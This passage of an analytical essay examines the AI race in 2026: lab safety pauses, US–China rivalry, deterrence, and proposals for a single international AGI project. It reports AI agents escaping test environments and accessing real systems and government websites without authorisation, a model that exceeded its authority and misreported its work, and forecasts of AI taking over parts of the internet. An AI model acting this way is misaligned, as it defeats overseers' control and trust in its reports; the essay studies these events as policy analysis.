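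He described the two companies differently in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, translates at length. He says many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the danger. He says people at Anthropic understand it well, but believe nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they have to get there first. If he is right about Anthropic, knowing the danger isn't enough to stop a race. In the model with enmity, a developer that fears disaster enough should hardly race. But a developer that thinks a rival would probably cause the disaster anyway has much less to lose by hurrying.

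However, Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. So the best-known witness for the claim was making a prediction about Anthropic.

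He left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest after six, so he received none. That is a good reason to think he was sincere. But four months is not long to learn how a company makes its safety decisions, and he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His statement may be stronger evidence than Coxon's, since he still works there and could more easily have said nothing. But a company can lack a plan because the problem is hard, and a developer with no rivals might lack one too. Competition would instead explain why Anthropic keeps building more capable models without a plan.

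Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, left at around the same time and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Resignations are a skewed sample of staff opinion because the most worried people are the most likely to leave, but the people who stay are also a skewed sample, and many of them own shares.

### The pauses of 2026

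Until recently, AI companies gave up fairly little by being cautious about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explained that the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. While models were that weak, a developer could hardly trade safety for speed. The events of 2026 are a better test of whether companies would make that trade, because by then the models could do real damage and stopping was expensive.

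That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Associated Press reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, and Meta delayed a Muse model.

OpenAI has given the most detail about what it stopped. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting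 it resume. Many workloads involving Astra, its next flagship model, had not yet resumed.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reported that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. This figure doesn't show how much the standards slow AI development, because it leaves out the computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor and the time its engineers spend. The new rules can also interrupt work. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff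 are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

According to the same document, before the incident OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Competition might explain this gap, since full monitoring is expensive. OpenAI may also have misjudged where the danger was, as a company without rivals could have done. Outsiders cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

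In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI also announced it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

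OpenAI had to choose between safety and performance when it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, and OpenAI could have sold that improvement but chose not to for the time being. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work.

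These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which evenly matched rivals abandon every precaution, because OpenAI stopped profitable work while competitors were close behind. But they don't show that OpenAI put safety first. A company racing as fast as it dared would also have stopped after incidents like these, to avoid lawsuits, new regulation and losing customers. A long pause that no incident had prompted, while a rival pulled ahead, would be much stronger evidence.

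The GPT-6.1 Astra delay comes closest to that, because OpenAI based the decision on its own tests and made it before the public had the model. But it announced the delay within days of disclosing the government-website incidents, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

The pauses were also short. Two weeks is far less than the 51 extra months that labs take in Gan's simulation when a common rule replaces the race, though the 51-month figure depends on Gan's assumptions about how dangerous the race is.

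### Requests to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, two months after a staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that developers also had to limit how fast capabilities advanced so that safety work could keep up.

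Amodei saw little value in a slowdown when people proposed one in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so a pause would have taught researchers little. By 2026 there was far more to study, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could reduce the risk substantially if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He warned that without enough safeguards, AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. Business Standard reports these arguments. The last is a forecast, and although Amodei sees unreleased models, he can't show outsiders the evidence behind it.

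One of the three steps in his plan was to give independent evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that employees have. He also wanted waivers from antitrust law, which might otherwise stop competing laboratories from coordinating their pace, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* explains. Anthropic had asked for something more formal in its February policy, which said that third parties should probably oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments were good enough.

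The other companies' leaders replied quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts nine hours in which the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. They did not all endorse the same thing:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. He welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting.
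- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In July he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed to the right path. He wants an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed independent auditors, but he wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and did not want a handful of companies to control it.

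Altman and Amodei disagree less about antitrust than it seems. A company can let in an outside evaluator without asking its rivals, so Altman is right that outside evaluation needn't wait. But competitors who agree to delay their products might well need legal protection.

Executives who ask for a joint slowdown are acting as developers in a prisoner's dilemma should, and their requests are some of the better evidence that the leaders feel trapped. Coxon, though critical, was also optimistic about coordination and thought the summer's incidents had made pacing agreements between American laboratories more workable.

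A cynic could read the same statements as good publicity, or as an attempt by the leading companies to keep their lead. The Indian Express reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. According to CBS News, Sacks thinks that companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings are turning into a panic. CBS News also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and it includes the common objection that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Huang also has a commercial interest, because a slower industry would probably buy fewer chips.

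None of the endorsements required the companies to give up much. A promise to admit evaluators has some substance, since outsiders can check whether a company has kept it, but a company can keep it without slowing its work.

By November the companies were again releasing flagship models within days of each other. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, rated "high" for AI self-improvement, less than eight weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Early signs of self-improving AI were one of the two warnings that led Amodei to write his essay.

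OpenAI maintains that it is going more slowly than it could. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it said it was pacing both development and releases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, as well as stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases, but nobody outside it has seen the schedule it would have kept without them.

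## Are the United States and China in an arms race toward AGI?

People who oppose an American slowdown usually argue that China would carry on regardless. As Thompson (2026) describes their reasoning in *How China Thinks About AI*, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson has often heard people in the AI industry defend American strategy just after admitting they were not experts on China.

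In international relations, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their military power in response to each other. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the race continues because new weapons make one state stronger relative to its rival, so the rival has to keep pace or become weaker. As in the security dilemma, fear alone can sustain the race. The label therefore fits AI only if governments drive the work, largely for military reasons, and both sides are trying to build much the same thing.

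So far, companies have driven the race toward AGI, mostly to make money. Unlike ballistic missiles, which only governments buy, AI has many ordinary users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million a month, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing each other even if the two governments lost interest. But a government can treat a private industry as a strategic asset, so a commercial race could turn into an arms race without anyone founding a weapons programme. Whether it does depends largely on what the two governments want from their AI industries.

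### What Washington wants

President Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner. He told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins AI "wins", and he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he played down that need because he worried about ceding America's edge to China, and that he said winning would help address the risks. It is hard to see how winning would help with loss of control, since a system that resists its operators is no safer if it was built in the United States.

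Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his promises to lead in it are not promises to build machines far beyond human ability. He told a rally in October that AI can become "too super" and needs watching, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. By contrast, when China hawks in the United States talk of "winning", they typically mean creating AI that improves itself by writing its own code and leaves China far behind, the podcaster Kaiser Kuo says in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck*.

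The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman thought at the time that this view was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China.

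Export controls are better evidence than speeches, because they cost American companies sales. Before November 2026, exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely from a data centre in a third country. The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

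- Suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.
- The rule can also reach chips that a data centre already has, if the centre later starts renting them to such customers.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

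The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at full speed would need about ten months to match the training compute of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a frontier model in 2026, and the rule will affect a lot of ordinary Chinese AI business as well as any attempt at AGI.

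The Commerce Department will judge applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. Still, Legal 500 calls it the Trump administration's most significant effort to regulate AI-related exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day. The American government is clearly trying to keep a rival behind, and that part of its policy resembles an arms race.

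### What Beijing and the Chinese laboratories want

Official Chinese writing is mostly about using AI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Communist Party journal 红旗文稿, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new tool of production and says that people want technology that extends human abilities, not a separate mind. He wants China to move from following to leading, but the goal is industrial strength, not AGI. He thinks China's main weakness is its dependence on foreign high-end training chips, and that its strengths include plentiful electricity and factories that can use AI.

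Chinese policy fits that description fairly well. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* describes a drive to lead the world in deploying AI. It also reports that in October the State Council asked for a "steady and cautious" pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries, to protect jobs.

Two Chinese academics draw the same contrast between China and the United States. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, says that Americans pursue the moment when machines surpass people and fear that China will get there first, while China prefers specialised systems with tangible returns. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises an essay by Huang Ping, who thinks the United States wants absolute victory and advises China to aim for rough parity. Neither academic sets government policy. Di also wants the Chinese state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to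 adopt Chinese AI, which is a race for markets. Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces Di's essay, considers Xi's belief that AI can fix China's problems no less messianic than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

The laboratories are more ambitious. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that creates them, a critical path to AGI. He also warned of new risks to human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

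China may not be able to compete on ambition alone. In a discussion translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tencent's Yao Shunyu says that China has many talented people who can quickly reproduce what others have shown to work, but perhaps too few who will bet on an unproven idea. He also names chipmaking machines as a bottleneck.

Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits on AI self-improvement. *如何给智能体划边界？* (肖, 2026) reports that Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed in November that AI be allowed to improve itself and make its own plans, but not to approve its own evolution or rewrite its ultimate goals. Fang argues that an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious, because it will treat human intervention as an obstacle if its goal outweighs its constraints.

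A more authoritative warning came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in mid-November. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a digest on the journal's website, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

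Some readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and jacquesthibs notes that the article may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. Most of the digest is about other problems, such as deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the small share of AI that poorer countries control. But it also says that no single country can contain these risks alone, which is a reason to cooperate rather than try to win a race. The article weakens the claim that China's leaders would never take loss of control seriously, but it is no evidence that they would accept a limit on their own laboratories.

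By late 2026, some companies in both countries were pursuing AGI, while both governments were competing over AI more generally. The US government was also trying to slow China down. "Technological rivalry" describes this better than "arms race toward AGI", which suggests two governments running rival AGI programmes. That could change quickly if either government decided that AGI would determine the balance of power.

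### How far behind is China?

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had about six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts". Trump said in September that the lead was about a year, according to Kommersant's *Дональд Трамп не видит в искусственном интеллекте угрозы для человечества*.

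An average over many tests hides large differences between skills. Colville reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity test, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from the model's training data. The tests also can't cover unreleased models, such as a finished model that OpenAI held back in September, so outsiders can't measure who leads in those.

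A lag in months measures how long ago American companies reached China's present level. China may need more or less time than that to reach the current American level. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a six-month lag could mean a large gap in ability, and a small lead might grow instead of shrinking.

China's position depends partly on the United States. American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, and 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American chips. American officials accuse Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. If this extraction explains much of China's progress, Chinese companies would find it harder to keep advancing on their own during an American slowdown than Thompson's opponents assume. Given time, they could still catch up to the level where the Americans had stopped, so the argument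 supports a slowdown of months better than one of years.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder, VOA reports.

### The case for winning

The argument for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Amodei wrote the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote both.

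The advantage might be economic as well. thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI could do most jobs, the amount of AI a country could run would determine its economic power, much as its labour force does now. On this view, it matters a great deal which country builds such AI first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the fear that if China gained a decisive advantage, American economic and military dominance would disappear, and some people think Western liberal democracy might too. An authoritarian government with obedient AI workers and soldiers would no longer need much cooperation from its citizens, so its rule might be very hard to end.

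People who worry about loss of control can also want an American lead, because a developer that is well ahead has room to be careful, as in Armstrong's two-team model. In his September essay, Amodei wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress, but he also wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). These aims are compatible in principle, but the Chinese foreign ministry replied to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

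A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. If every month counts, as Sacks says, the leader has no time to give up for that work.

Someone who wants America to win doesn't have to oppose safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt. That seems plausible for testing and reporting requirements, but much less so for a one-year pause, which is longer than the measured gap between the two countries.

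### What if the case for racing is right?

Katzke and Futerman ask what else follows from two beliefs that a supporter of the race must hold. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't try to settle whether superintelligence is coming or how dangerous it would be.

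AI could give a country a decisive advantage only through a sudden leap in military power. If it improved armies gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep up. The leap would also have to be large enough to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might mainly benefit whichever country spread it through its economy best, even if another country built it first.

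Now suppose that both beliefs are true and the United States begins a project. China and Russia would see it as a threat to their existence and might attack before it succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. This contradicts the belief that states are well informed.
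- The project stays secret. That is probably impossible at the scale it would need.
- The rival thinks it can win. Then the race is close, and neither side can count on victory.

This step in the argument is less certain than it looks. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet bomb programme, so states don't always strike when a rival is about to erase their advantage. But the parallel is only partial, because the United States faced the loss of its superiority, whereas China would fear permanent subjection.

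Even if there is no war, the state still has to control what it builds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. In theory, loss of control is most likely during the same sudden leap that would make superintelligence decisive, because people would have the least time to notice that something is wrong. A race adds pressure to finish before the safeguards are ready.

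Finally, even if the system obeys its controllers, they would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and the public would have had no say in a hurried, secret project. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each would rather hold back as long as the other does. To illustrate what this requires, suppose victory is worth 1, a world in which neither side builds superintelligence is worth 0.7, and every other outcome is worth 0. A state that races alone has an 80% chance of avoiding war, then an 80% chance of keeping control, and then an 80% chance of preserving its own political system, so it succeeds about 51% of the time. If both race, each has half that chance of success.

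| One state's expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.70 | 0 |
| It races | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With these numbers, a state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. It should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 42%. Inspections would help by lowering that estimate. But if a world without superintelligence were worth only 0.5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An American official who expected China to gain ground steadily in such a world might well value it that low.

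The dispute therefore depends on how dangerous a race is and how bad the alternative would be, and Katzke and Futerman settle neither question. Their argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, decisive leap and think the United States could safely make it alone. It barely applies to people who want American companies to lead for ordinary commercial reasons, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

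Katzke and Futerman also expected that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, because OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public and rates it "high" for self-improvement. If superintelligence is developed from commercial models like this one, there might be no separate project for inspectors to find.

### Could each side deter the other?

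The threat of attack might also keep both sides from racing, because a state that expects its rivals to disable any bid for sole control of superintelligence has less reason to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, and they want governments to make it stable.

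*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes deterrence seriously because it slows both countries, whereas in a race each tries to slow the other while speeding itself up. Deterrence would matter most if there were good evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, was close. But the paper also objects that threats can escalate into war, and that deterrence is likely to delay AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It adds that if states learned to protect their projects against lesser forms of interference, they could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

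Deterrence also needs a clear line. In the Cold War, each side could recognise a nuclear attack. It is much harder to say which training run amounts to a bid for dominance, especially when several American companies are releasing more capable models every few months. A government could threaten ordinary business if it drew the line too early, but might act too late if it waited for certainty. Others doubt that the present situation would deter anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a post by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

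### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh later titled a chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction".

There is some evidence that each side listens to the other's rhetoric. Huang Ping bases his advice to China on his belief that Americans want absolute victory. ABC News reports that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's remarks in his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. Katzke and Futerman think that Americans who write about using AI for military superiority give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

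One reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. China depends on foreign chips that the United States restricts, and changing the vocabulary would not make either government trust the other. Zhipu and Tencent would also have commercial reasons to want self-improving AI even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race. Government actions may affect the rivalry more than rhetoric does. Yang Jianlei argues in 红旗文稿 that outside pressure pushes China to develop its own chips and software, so the export controls may be strengthening the effort they are meant to hold back.

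But rivals can pursue different goals, and what their leaders say may influence which one they choose. A Chinese government that wants AI mainly for its factories has little reason to spend heavily on superintelligence. If American leaders keep insisting that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, Beijing has a reason to reconsider. jacquesthibs expects that Chinese companies' relative lack of interest in superintelligence could change quickly, as attitudes in the West have begun to.

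## What would a single international AGI project look like?

Governments that wanted to build AGI together would have to decide who belongs to the project, how members vote, who does the engineering and what everyone else has to stop doing. Two proposals would give one international body a monopoly and describe it in some detail. MAGIC, from 2023, would be a guarded laboratory that built more capable systems only after showing that its existing ones were safe. "Intelsat for AGI", from January 2026, would be a consortium in which the United States held most of the shares and existing AI companies did the building. Many other plans are called "a CERN for AI", and most of them would let rival developers continue.

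### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The project's monopoly would come from a ban on large training runs anywhere else. Governments that joined would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any run above the limit, and would check that other members did the same. The suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that about 32 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could reach it in a year, so the ban would affect many developers besides the big AI companies.

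A footnote in the proposal describes a scheme with two thresholds. Above a "Frontier Threshold", developers would face close monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by their own government. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", governments would prohibit training by default. The paper gives no figures for either and doesn't say how they relate to 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, so that is presumably the Horizon Threshold, and the Frontier Threshold would be lower.

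MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can interpret and whose limits they can predict. Their first goal would be a provably safe system that matched existing models. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems, and otherwise they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that these safer designs work, so MAGIC could spend years on its first step.

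MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems and check their results for danger before releasing the results. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if its work so far looked safe enough. In the meantime, it would presumably keep the GPT-4-level models in-house for study.

For security, MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet and divide its scientists into compartments, so that few people knew the whole design. Staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, prison if they leaked secrets, and a ban on similar work after they left. Even safety research would need vetting before anyone shared it, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model might also make the largest models outside MAGIC much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United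 States and China. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would allow more variety but be harder to secure.

The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is cited as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The American public knew nothing about it, but Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs passed on the bomb's design. That makes it a worrying example for a laboratory whose work foreign governments would badly want to steal.

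Any country could join the treaty, but only selected experts would work on the most advanced systems. Members would share the scientific results, which cost almost nothing to copy. If general-purpose systems later began to automate much of the economy, members would share the profits too.

MAGIC has no voting rule, so the proposal doesn't settle who would decide whether a system was safe enough for the laboratory to move on to the next one. That is probably the most important decision the laboratory would face. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't assess whether the plan is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then turn those bans into a treaty, and then set up the laboratory.

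### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a voting rule in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He borrows much of his design from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The main idea, as summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. That should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

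MacAskill calls the plan tentative and is sure that many of its details are wrong. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill would like the allies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, because together they could bargain for more.

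Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its presence would make China less likely to join. It could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories. MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could join later as an ordinary member. Very large companies could also buy non-voting shares.

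Countries that did not join could still benefit if they remained "in good standing". They would have to show that they had not trained models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and they would have to refrain from attacking members. In return, they would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut non-members that were not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

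The project would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He wants the project to start fairly soon, because governments may be unwilling to pay several times that much.

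MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a large lead would be worth it, because the project could then slow down when AI systems were good enough to do safety research themselves. MAGIC would slow down at the start. To succeed, MAGIC has to make progress on safety with fairly weak models, while MacAskill's project has to be willing and able to stop after spending a trillion dollars or more on going faster.

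The monopoly MacAskill proposes is also narrower. A member could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. A companion note in Forethought's series argues that the project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. If they can, a company might get permission to train a huge model for medical work. MAGIC's limit would forbid such a model regardless of its purpose.

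### What could the United States decide alone?

In MacAskill's plan, votes follow shares.

| Shareholder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |

The last 10% would be divided among countries, half of it equally and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% and a very small country about 0.03%. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would get money from these free shares but no votes.

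Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass any of them even if every other shareholder voted no, and none could pass without its support.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The draft treaty lists these:

- choosing the company that builds AGI
- limiting the goals and values that the AI may have, for instance so that it is not loyal to one country or person
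- deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run it) or passing commercial rights to a company
- excluding a would-be member, or ruling on whether an outside country is in good standing
- enforcing the project's agreements or amending the treaty.

If the United States wanted to deploy a new model and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed, the motion would still fail because five founders are too few. At least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also have to support it, so those four countries could block any major decision by voting together.

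The motion must also pass the other test. Suppose that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 1.9%. The United States and five allies would have 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3 points from the remaining founders or later investors. If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67%, just enough to pass. If one of the smaller founders did not agree, the others would need votes from later investors.

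However, the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the rule about founders. It requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could give the United States much more power. If the project counts only voting shares, how much more depends on which shares carry votes.

| Who holds voting shares | US share of the votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The founders only | 78% | None |
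| The founders, and countries that bought all 23 points on sale | 58% | 8 |
| Every shareholder | 52% | 14.7 |

When the project began, only the founders would have bought shares. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then deploy AGI, release its weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. It would keep that power until other countries held more than 11 percentage points of the voting shares, and companies could delay this by buying shares. The lack of a stronger check is probably an oversight, because the same note says American power should be meaningfully constrained in the most important decisions, but the allies would need to correct it before signing.

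The list of major decisions omits some important choices, including whether the project should start or pause a training run, change the compute limit for everyone else, or let someone exceed that limit. As drafted, each of these seems to need only a simple majority, so Washington could decide them alone. A "responsible scaling policy", which would set conditions for continuing development and might require a pause in some circumstances, would need two-thirds of the votes. If allies wanted to pause for a reason the policy didn't cover, they could not outvote the United States.

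### Stopping a member from taking over

Voting rights would matter little if the United States could seize the project once AGI worked. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the contractors would probably be American. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards.

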